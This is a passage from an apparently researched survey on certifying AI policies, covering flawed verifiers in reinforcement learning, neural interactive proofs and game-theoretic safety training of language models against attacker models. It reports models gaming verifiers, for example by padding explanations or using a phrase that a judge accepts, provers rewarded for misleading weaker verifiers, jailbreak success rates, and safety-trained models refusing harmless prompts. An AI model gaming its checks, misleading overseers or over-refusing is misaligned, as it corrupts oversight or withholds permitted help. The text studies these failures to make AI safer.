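However, if both machines do break down 0.1% of the time, the choice was optimal, and a user who tolerates a gap of up to 5 would reject it needlessly. The certificate is also too cautious if the machines share a power supply that causes all their breakdowns, because any error in the breakdown rate then affects both equally and the gap is zero whatever the rate is. A checker could avoid this mistake by comparing the two policies within each possible model, but that is usually much harder to calculate than the two extremes separately.

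Caution can also change which policy a developer chooses. Suppose a third machine earns only 0.9 per step but never breaks down, so it is worth 90. A developer who wants the best worst-case result would choose it over the first machine. The third machine is worth 6.5 more than the first if the first breaks down 0.2% of the time, but 1 less if the simulator's 0.1% is correct and 10 less if the first never breaks down.

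Widening the range makes it more likely to contain the real environment but makes these drawbacks worse. The range must also allow for the right kinds of error. If an operator can switch off both machines but the model leaves this event out, no range of breakdown rates will cover it.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Researchers disagree about whether this approach could support formal guarantees for advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model.

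Their strongest argument is that the model can allow wide ranges for uncertain quantities instead of predicting them exactly. A proof that covers a whole range holds wherever the true value lies within it. Engineers can similarly show that a bridge will hold any load up to a limit without predicting the traffic. Developers can also choose tasks and equipment that are easier to model, and monitor the system so that a simpler controller takes over when observations leave the permitted range.

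Andrew Dickson argues against such hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model, which is always an approximation. In his view, the most worrying threats involve things like human bodies and societies. Nobody has a detailed enough model of these, or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one.

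Under the simulation bound, keeping the simulator's contribution to the gap below 1 when γ = 0.99 requires t to be about 0.00005 or less. Ruling out an unmodelled failure of that probability by direct testing, with 95% confidence, takes about 60,000 trials without a failure for a single state and action. At γ = 0.999, it takes about six million. Repeating a trial that many times under the same conditions may be possible for a valve or a circuit, but not for a political crisis.

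Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is therefore most convincing for engineered systems with known physical limits, short tasks and reliable ways to recover. Wider ranges can make up for some ignorance about people and institutions, but ranges wide enough to be credible may allow so many outcomes that no useful policy passes. Monitoring helps only if the warning comes while the backup controller can still prevent the harm.

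## Policies trained against their own checker

A developer with a checker can train the policy until it passes, and might also train the program that supplies the certificate. This is safe if the check is sound, because a false claim has no valid certificate for training to find. If the check is only accurate on average, training favours whatever the checker accepts, including false claims.

In the two-state example, where the policy "stay" is 8 below optimal, suppose a program learns to choose the function W that minimizes the certified gap. If the checker tests the inequality in both states, the certified gap can't fall below 8, however long the program trains. But if the checker tests only the states that the policy visits, the program can bring the gap to zero by understating the value of B. Minimizing the certified gap is therefore enough to produce a false certificate, even if nobody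 intends to deceive.

### How selection finds the errors

If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates, the chance that it rejects all of 500 independent ones is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore above 99%.

If good candidates are rare, most of the accepted ones may be bad. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and the checker accepts every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts 100 good ones and 999 bad ones. About 91% of the accepted candidates are bad, even though the checker judges 99% of all candidates correctly.

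If the checker's errors are independent from run to run, repeating the test solves the problem. With a 1% error rate, a bad candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of passing three runs. Repetition doesn't help when the checker always errs on the same kind of candidate, and a policy can learn to produce that kind. For example, a checker might accept any answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of wrong answers. A language model that learns to use the phrase every time will always pass, even when its answers are wrong. If the 1% error were purely random, the model could not raise the pass rate of its wrong answers by changing how it writes them.

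*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case of this kind, in which language models acting as judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

Such errors matter in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models to reason. In this method, a checker called the verifier scores each answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifiers that consistently misjudge answers with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slowed, stopped improving too early or collapsed.

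### Training against seven flawed verifiers

To see what a flawed verifier does to a model, researchers need to know the true quality of everything the model writes during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can calculate that quality. The task uses gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests, such as a request to send an email. Ten features describe each request, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. These features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so the program can store the gate's decision for every combination. A language model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation of why the gate made that decision.

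A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and leaves out the rest. The exact verifier first finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and no longer does if any feature is removed from the set. It then calculates precision, the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason, and recall, the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excess length or for stating the wrong decision. For example, one explanation cited eight features, three of which belonged to minimal sufficient reasons. Its recall was 1 and its precision 0.375, so it scored 2 × 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 0.55.

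Arunkumar and colleagues weakened this verifier in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. At each step the model wrote eight explanations of one decision. Training then made explanations that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores affected training only in the control runs.

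The researchers also audited each verifier on explanations with known flaws. The audits measured selection error, which is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations (ties count as half), and whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The table's final column gives the model's true score on gates it had not seen in training, which was 0.731 at the start. Entries with two figures report two runs.

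| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
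| Noise, 5% | Misreads whether the text cites a feature, 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
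| Language-model judge | Relies on a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the unseen gates reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The sufficiency verifier gave the maximum score to the explanation with eight features. The padded explanations didn't get longer, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding.

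The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight usually received the same score. Because none was above average, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Its true score ended about where it had started, although the verifier's score was a perfect 1.

Noise of 15% or 30% did as much harm as the verifiers that the model learned to exploit. But the noisy verifiers' scores ended up below the true scores, by about 0.15 in the first 15% run, while the sufficiency verifier's scores were far above the true ones. A developer relying on a noisy verifier would have underestimated the model, which is the safer error for a certificate. The harm also depended on the training method. With an earlier method that didn't limit the size of each update, the true score under 15% noise fell to 0.083. That method was unstable even with the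 exact verifier, and one of those runs ended at 0.401.

The other three verifiers did little or no harm. After training, the out-of-date verifier's scores were more than 0.3 too low, but it still ranked explanations nearly correctly. Training compares explanations only within a group, so subtracting the same amount from every score has no effect.

### What the audit predicted

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

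loss of true score ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The loss is relative to the average of the exact-verifier runs. The factor b is 1.81 for verifiers whose average error is positive and 0.77 for those whose average error is negative. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps had a learning signal, so the formula gives a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20.

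The close match is weak evidence, because the researchers chose b after seeing the results. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the formula predicted a loss of 0.31 for the sufficiency verifier, but the measured loss was 0.08. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula predicted 0.39 and the measured loss was 0.03. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none explained the smaller losses.

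The direction of the effect was more consistent. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. For a given selection error, verifiers that scored too generously again lowered the true score more, though the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 10. The audit can therefore help a developer reject a dangerous verifier, but it can't predict how much training will lower true performance.

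The audit also can't predict the type of failure without information about the model. The outcome-only verifier had the largest selection error, but a developer would need a short trial run to discover that nearly all its scores would be equal. The audit could detect blindness to padding because the researchers had included explanations that cite every feature, but an audit can easily miss a weakness that nobody thought to test.

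### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Cai and colleagues describe a verifier by the probability ρ₀ that it accepts a wrong answer and the probability ρ₁ that it rejects a right one. If ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 instead of 1, and wrong answers receive 0.1 instead of 0.

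Their backward correction changes the reward so that its average is right:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₀) ÷ (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

An accepted answer now earns 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14. Right answers earn 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The two error rates must add up to less than 1. As their sum approaches 1, the division makes individual rewards very large and training erratic.

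The forward correction avoids the division and needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, training therefore pushes only against wrong answers, which makes right ones more likely.

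To estimate ρ₁, Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model. Suppose the main verifier accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the second verifier overturns one of the six sampled rejections. Scaled up to all 60 rejections, that gives an estimate of ten false rejections. If the 40 accepted answers are all correct, there are an estimated 50 correct answers in total, so the estimate of ρ₁ is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%.

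The researchers tested this method on four language models with a rule-based verifier for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | Language-model judge | Second verifier and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
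| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the results of training with the rule-based verifier. Replacing that verifier with a language-model judge lowered the average for every model and left the Llama model worse than before training.

The gains were larger when the researchers added errors that depended on an answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered the smaller Qwen model's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

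The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. Under the random-error model, right answers already receive higher rewards than wrong ones without any correction, so an idealized training method would move in the right direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every reward has no effect in the idealized calculation, but they argue that it matters in practice, where batches are small and the training program limits each update. They also warn that the usual step of rescaling rewards within each group cancels both corrections, so they left that step out.

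A more serious limitation is the assumption that, among answers of equal correctness, the checker's errors don't depend on what the model writes. In the example with the phrase, ρ₀ is 0.01 before training. If the checker never rejects a right answer, an accepted answer earns (1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99 = 1 after the backward correction, so a wrong answer with the phrase still earns the full reward. As the model adopts the phrase, the true value of ρ₀ rises towards 1. Measuring ρ₀ again doesn't help, because the formula divides by zero when ρ₀ reaches 1.

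The test with format-dependent errors didn't cover this case. The false rejection rate ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the format, but the false acceptance rate was always 20%, so no format made a wrong answer more likely to pass. Cai and colleagues recommend combining their corrections with a stronger verifier when superficial features of an answer can predict the checker's mistakes.

### Verifiers that learn to question

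Another approach is to train the verifier as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) pairs a weak but trusted verifier network with a more capable but untrusted prover network. The verifier can question the prover before deciding whether to accept a claim.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory. Suppose a prover claims that two objects are different, but the verifier can't tell them apart. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shows it to the prover and asks which it is. If the objects are identical, the prover can only guess, and its chance of answering 20 such questions correctly is about one in a million. The verifier doesn't need to understand how an honest prover tells the objects apart.

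A valid proof system must be complete, meaning that the verifier accepts true claims with high probability when it interacts with the intended prover. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability when it interacts with any prover.

In the basic neural version, the two networks take turns sending messages until the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier's training loss is its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false one. The prover's loss is lower when the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day analyse this as a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then plays its best response. The equilibrium of such a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system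 if and only if they are approximately at this equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium. Ordinary training lowers the average error on a sample of claims, but soundness concerns the worst error on any claim. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third network that searches for difficult claims, and updating the prover faster than the verifier so that the prover stays close to its best reply to the verifier. Their experiments did not use all of these methods.

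In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each had the same structure. After training with the prover, it classified matching pairs almost perfectly. It could query the prover about a random point in one graph and check whether the prover found a similar point in the other. A protocol without queries brought no improvement.

The other experiment used programming problems. Hammond and Adam-Day took two correct solutions to each problem and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer of these than the lone verifier.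 However, a change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate too, so part of its original disadvantage came from the original training method.

These results measure errors against the provers that took part. Soundness concerns a larger quantity:

soundness error = max over false claims x and provers p′ of P(verifier accepts x after questioning p′)

Once the verifier is trained and fixed, the prover that attains this maximum is a best response to it. A trained prover, like a trained attacker in Go, gives only a lower bound on the maximum. The programming test was also easier than the worst case because the prover could argue for a faulty program but couldn't choose the fault. A policy that writes its own code could search for the bugs that the verifier is most likely to miss.

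Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method, in its current form, as a guarantee of safety. They add that the training rewards a powerful prover for misleading a weaker verifier, and that this skill could also work on people.

### Safeguards and their limits

A small exact checker, such as one that tests the inequalities in a certificate, removes the problem if its code and its model of the environment are correct. If either contains mistakes, training may produce a policy that exploits them. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Shreshth Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks with automated tests. In 28.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted an incorrect solution. A checker can also be inexact where it has to interpret text. In the experiments with gates, a fixed program first decides which features an explanation cites, and the later calculations are exact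 only for that list. The researchers compared the program's readings with a language model's, but not with people's.

A developer can keep a second check out of training and use it only on the finished policy. This works best if the two checks have different weaknesses. Testing a model trained against the sufficiency verifier with the recall-only verifier would not catch padding, because neither verifier penalizes it. Even an exact score can hide the damage if the test cases are unsuitable. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real sets of access rules, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779. It cited nearly everything, which raised its recall more than it lowered its precision. The differences in overall score were within sampling error, but that score alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect this model.

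The second check also loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until a policy passes. If the check wrongly passes 5% of bad policies, and its errors are independent from one policy to the next, the chance that at least one of 20 bad policies passes is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the check could pass no more than about one bad policy in 400.

Random questions stop a supplier from preparing for a known test if the checker chooses them after the supplier has committed to the policy and certificate. They are effective only if a false claim fails a large share of them. In the game with two objects, a dishonest prover fails half the questions. But a false value function might violate its inequality in only one state out of a million, and a checker who tests 1,000 random states would have a 0.1% chance of finding the violation. Interactive proofs in complexity theory rely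 on questions that a false claim is likely to fail, but such questions may be hard to find for a neural network's policy.

A developer can also measure the checker's errors on candidates optimized to pass it. These errors can be much larger than those on ordinary candidates. In the audit by Arunkumar and colleagues, the recall-only verifier's scores were too high by 0.052 on average, but it gave the model trained against it 0.974 when the true score was 0.692, an excess of 0.282. Measuring these errors requires a more reliable way to judge the optimized candidates, which may take too many resources to use throughout training but be practical for a few hundred cases.

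The result is still a lower bound on how badly the checker can fail, because a more capable model may find errors that a weaker one misses. In one repeat experiment, training the small model Phi-3.5-mini against the sufficiency verifier lowered its true score by 0.017, which was within sampling error. When the same model first received more preparatory training, the drop was 0.087. The experiments included no model with more than about four billion parameters, so the size of the drop for larger models is unknown.

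## From an optimality certificate to a safety guarantee

An optimality claim compares a policy with its alternatives, while a safety claim usually sets a threshold that the worst outcome must not cross. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers, with no penalty for hitting people. The policy that delivers the most, 100 parcels an hour, cuts through an aisle where people work and hits someone about once a month. A checker can correctly certify that this policy's gap is zero. A slower policy that avoids the aisle is safe because it hits nobody, but it delivers only 80 parcels an hour, so its gap is 20.

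A bound on what an opponent can gain is enough to prove a threshold claim if the reward includes the harm. For example, suppose an episode scores −1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is then minus the probability of harm, so a checker who proves that no opponent can push the value below −0.001 has proved that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if another policy would do better.

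An upper bound on a policy's exploitability gives a floor on its worst-case value if the checker also has a lower bound on v\*, the value of the game. The worst-case value is v\* minus the exploitability. If some simple policy, such as shutting the machine down, earns 0 whatever the opponent does, then v\* is at least 0. A policy with an exploitability of at most 0.001 therefore never averages less than −0.001.

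### What verifiers can prove about neural policies

Most methods for verifying neural policies check directly whether a policy meets a threshold. Marzari and colleagues classify these methods by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, and by whether it covers one decision or many.

| Guarantee | One decision | A whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | No input in a stated region leads to a forbidden action | No run from the stated starting points reaches a dangerous state |
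| Probabilistic | The chance of a forbidden action in the region is below a limit | The chance that a run breaks a rule is below a limit |

In their example of a single decision, a robot's laser sensor shows an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains every reading within a given noise limit, and the forbidden action is to move forward. An exact solver returns either a reading that triggers this action or a proof that there is none. A faster method computes conservative bounds, and if these are too loose to settle the question, the program divides the region and tries again.

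A guarantee for one decision doesn't extend to a whole run, because small errors can accumulate until the robot reaches a situation outside the region. Covering the whole run requires a model of the environment, and errors in that model can affect the result just as simulator errors do. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison cover more than one step.

Other methods try to find every input that leads to a forbidden action. On one benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90.5% of the unsafe region. The sampling method is useful for debugging, but supporting a threshold claim also requires accounting for the part of the region it missed.

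The survey's comparisons use small networks on tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Language models are much larger, and their inputs vary in length. They are also transformers, whose attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, as many verifiers require. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, strategic opponents and rare failures over long runs among the open problems, and a language model open to the public involves all three.

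### A safety theorem for language models

Some researchers have tried to get a guarantee from game theory instead. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an attacker that writes a prompt and a defender that answers it. A reward model, another network trained to judge answers, scores the exchange from −1 to 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. A plain refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

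Their theorem is that, if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, for a score of −1.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1.
3. At equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by switching, so the equilibrium score must already be −1.
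4. A defender who refused every prompt would score 0, so the defender could gain by switching. The policies were therefore not at equilibrium.

Training can't be expected to reach an exact equilibrium, so a checker needs an approximate version. Let V be the defender's average score when the two policies play each other, and let s(x) be its average score on prompt x. An attacker who switches to sending x every time gains V − s(x). In an ε-equilibrium nobody can gain more than ε, so for every prompt x:

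s(x) ≥ V − ε

If V is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, the defender's average score s(x) is at least 0.5 on every prompt x. A checker who doesn't know V can still bound s(x), because in the equilibrium the defender can gain at most ε by switching policies. Refusing everything would score 0, so V is at least −ε, and s(x) is at least −2ε.

The first inequality needs only an upper bound on what the attacker can gain. V is easy to estimate by letting the two policies play, so ε is the difficult part.

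### How close training comes to equilibrium

Nobody has computed ε for a trained language model. This would require finding the lowest-scoring prompt, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 fragments each. A trained attacker would give only a lower bound on ε. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. They observe that the defender's rate of avoiding harmful answers settles near 100% during training. That result concerns V, since it comes from play against the current attacker, and it puts no upper limit on what a different attacker could gain.

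Their own tests show that ε is large. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and tested it on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The trained model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of them. In these tests it always chose its most probable next word, so it would answer the same prompt the same way every time. In the theorem's scoring, s(x) is −1 for each prompt that got a harmful answer, and an attacker who kept sending one of these prompts would gain V + 1. With ε = V + 1, the inequality becomes s(x) ≥ −1, which is true of every policy. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about this model, although training did make it safer.

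The game used in training also has a weaker approximate guarantee than the one in the theorem. The attacker receives a starting request and must rewrite it without changing its intent, rather than sending whatever it likes. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely requests, and the attacker finds a way to rewrite one of them that lowers the defender's score from 1 to −1. The attacker's average gain is only 2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002. Even if ε were proven to be 0.0002, the defender could still answer that request unsafely every time. The experiments used 26,000 starting requests, so ε would have to be extremely small to protect each one.

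### What the reward counts as safe

The theorem's score is also simpler than the training reward. A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the prompt and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. One part of the reward depends on whether the answer is harmful, and the other encourages the defender to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. The table shows the defender's total if each part is worth 1 point.

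| Prompt as judged | Defender's answer | Harm part | Refusal part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With these weights, if an attacker disguises a harmful request so that the classifier judges it harmless, a harmful answer earns as much as a refusal. A score of 0 then no longer implies safety, so the proof fails. Making the harm part larger than the refusal part fixes this.

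No choice of weights helps when the classifier mislabels the answer. A defender at an exact equilibrium would be safe only according to the classifier's labels, and training tends to find a checker's errors. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that their gains are real. First, a model trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested with WildGuard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the one trained with WildGuard. Second, separate judges found that attacks that adapt to the model succeeded less often. Third, the model improved on benchmarks that, according to the paper, use predefined labels instead of a classifier. This is good evidence that the average improvement isn't specific to one classifier. However, the theorem covers every prompt, so a single error shared by the classifiers would make its conclusion false.

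Two further rewards aren't zero-sum. Both players earn points for following a required format, and the attacker earns points for preserving the intent of the starting request. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues propose treating these rewards as rules about which policies the players may use. The game is still zero-sum among the permitted policies, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged.

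The conclusion may be right, but the proof doesn't establish it. One proposed rule requires the defender not to refuse harmless prompts, which excludes the defender in step 4, who refuses everything. Another requires the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts, which may exclude the attacker in step 2. Step 4 could instead use a defender who refuses harmful prompts and answers the others safely, if such a defender exists. Even if both steps were repaired, the guarantee would cover only attackers who follow the rules.

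Training enforces the rules only through penalties, so a player can still break them. Liu and colleagues argue that sufficiently heavy penalties bring the solution close to that of the game with strict rules. They don't calculate how heavy the penalties must be or how close the solution comes.

### Unsafe answers that an average hides

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt can produce both safe and unsafe answers. Suppose there are two prompts. The best possible score on the first is 0, which the defender gets by refusing. On the second, the defender gives an excellent answer worth 1 in 60% of cases and an unsafe answer worth −1 in the other 40%, for an average of 0.2. The attacker always sends the first prompt because the defender scores lower on it. The defender can't improve its score there, and changing its answers to the second prompt wouldn't affect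 the result because the attacker never sends it. The two policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, although the defender would answer the second prompt unsafely 40% of the time.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *MAGIC* and use a stricter condition, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to answer every prompt as well as possible, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, and they define an answer as unsafe if it scores below 0. If the defender sometimes gave a lower-scoring answer to a prompt, it could raise its average score on that prompt by always giving the best one. It must therefore give only answers with the highest score, which is at least 0, so every answer it can produce is safe.

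The approximate version of this result limits the probability of an unsafe answer. Suppose that, on some prompt, the defender's average score is within ε of the highest possible score m, and that it gives an unsafe answer, scoring −1, with probability p. Its average is then at most (1 − p)m − p, so it falls short of m by at least p(m + 1). Since m is at least 0, this shortfall is at least p, so p is at most ε. For example, if a defender is within 0.001 of the best score on every prompt, it gives an unsafe answer to each prompt with probability at most 0.001.

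That condition is much harder to check than an ordinary ε-equilibrium, because it concerns the best available answer to every prompt. Wen and colleagues say computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable. They approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turn, holding one fixed while the other trains.

Their safety proof also doesn't depend on the attacker, because the best answer to a prompt depends only on the prompt. In practice, training can cover only a small fraction of prompts, and the attacker influences which ones the defender trains on. Whether a trained attacker's prompts are more useful than those on a fixed list has to be tested by experiment.

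### A game that isn't zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) that the zero-sum assumption is a mistake. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Such attacks teach the defender little about harmful requests.

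In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. It wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or steers away from a harmless one, so it can't win by writing gibberish. The attacker and defender are separate networks, whereas Liu and colleagues train one network to play both parts. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions can't be a safe defender.

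Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium, but they don't derive a safety guarantee from it. The defender is penalized for moving away from the original model, so it can't rule out unsafe answers entirely. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the original model multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. They use β = 0.1. Suppose the original model gives a safe and an unsafe answer equally often, and the safe one's reward is higher by 1, which in their setup means that the judge prefers it 73% of the time. The safe answer then becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the unsafe one, but a service with millions of users would still produce the unsafe one.

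The other two methods also penalize departures from the original model, although neither safety theorem includes that penalty.

### What the experiments found

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B with starting requests from WildJailbreak and tested it on the same four collections of adversarial prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer before and after training. Each group used a different judge for these tests.

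| Test prompts | Liu and colleagues (WildGuard) | Wen and colleagues (Qwen3Guard) | Paulus and colleagues (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 2.3 | 38.6 → 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 69.6 → 8.5 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 36.3 → 10.3 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 |

Training lowered the rate in every case. The figures before training differ by as much as 17 points on WildJailbreak, even though they all describe the same model. Differences between the judges, and perhaps in other details of the tests, therefore shift the result by about as much as some of the training effects researchers hope to measure.

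The later groups also retested the model that Liu and colleagues had released. On the DAN prompts, Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% for both the released model and the original, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The released model may differ from the one in the published table.

The choice of judge matters most for models that have trained against a similar one. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train their model and to judge it in the table. On undisguised HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard classified 25.0% of the original model's answers as harmful, and GPT-4o classified 25.6% as harmful in a separate test. After training, the figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. The tests may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if training partly taught the model to satisfy Qwen3Guard.

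Liu and colleagues also tested whether training the attacker helps, by comparing their method with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed prompts and to 37.2% with the full method. On DAN the rates were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Training both sides also made the attacker's prompts more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides trained.

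Paulus and colleagues found a similar benefit on WildJailbreak, where the rate was 16.6% with a fixed attacker and 8.5% with a trained one. Two technical choices had larger effects. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing two, and 49.5% when the latest version of each model, rather than a running average of recent versions, wrote the training examples.

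Wen and colleagues got the opposite result on the same prompts, with 12.7% for a fixed attacker and 19.8% for the full method. But the fixed attacker produced an overcautious defender, which complied with 81.2% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% for the full method. With no attacker, the defender complied with only 49.6% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. In their experiment, a trained attacker seems to have improved the balance between caution and usefulness more than it improved resistance to attack.

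The model that Paulus and colleagues trained looks less safe under attacks that adapt to it than under fixed prompts. Two methods in which a language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded in 45.0% and 48.8% of cases against the original Qwen model, and in 7.2% and 10.0% against the trained version. A third method uses the model's internal calculations and often produces unreadable text, which AdvGame wasn't designed to resist. It succeeded in 61.6% of cases against the original model and 25.3% against the trained version.

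The model that Wen and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the WildGuardTest prompts. But when attackers spread a request over several turns and could try ten strategies, they succeeded on 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests, and the success rate fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of four requests that could easily be chance.

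Safety training also made some models comply with fewer harmless prompts. The Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained complied with 69.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8%.

### Evidence for a bounded claim

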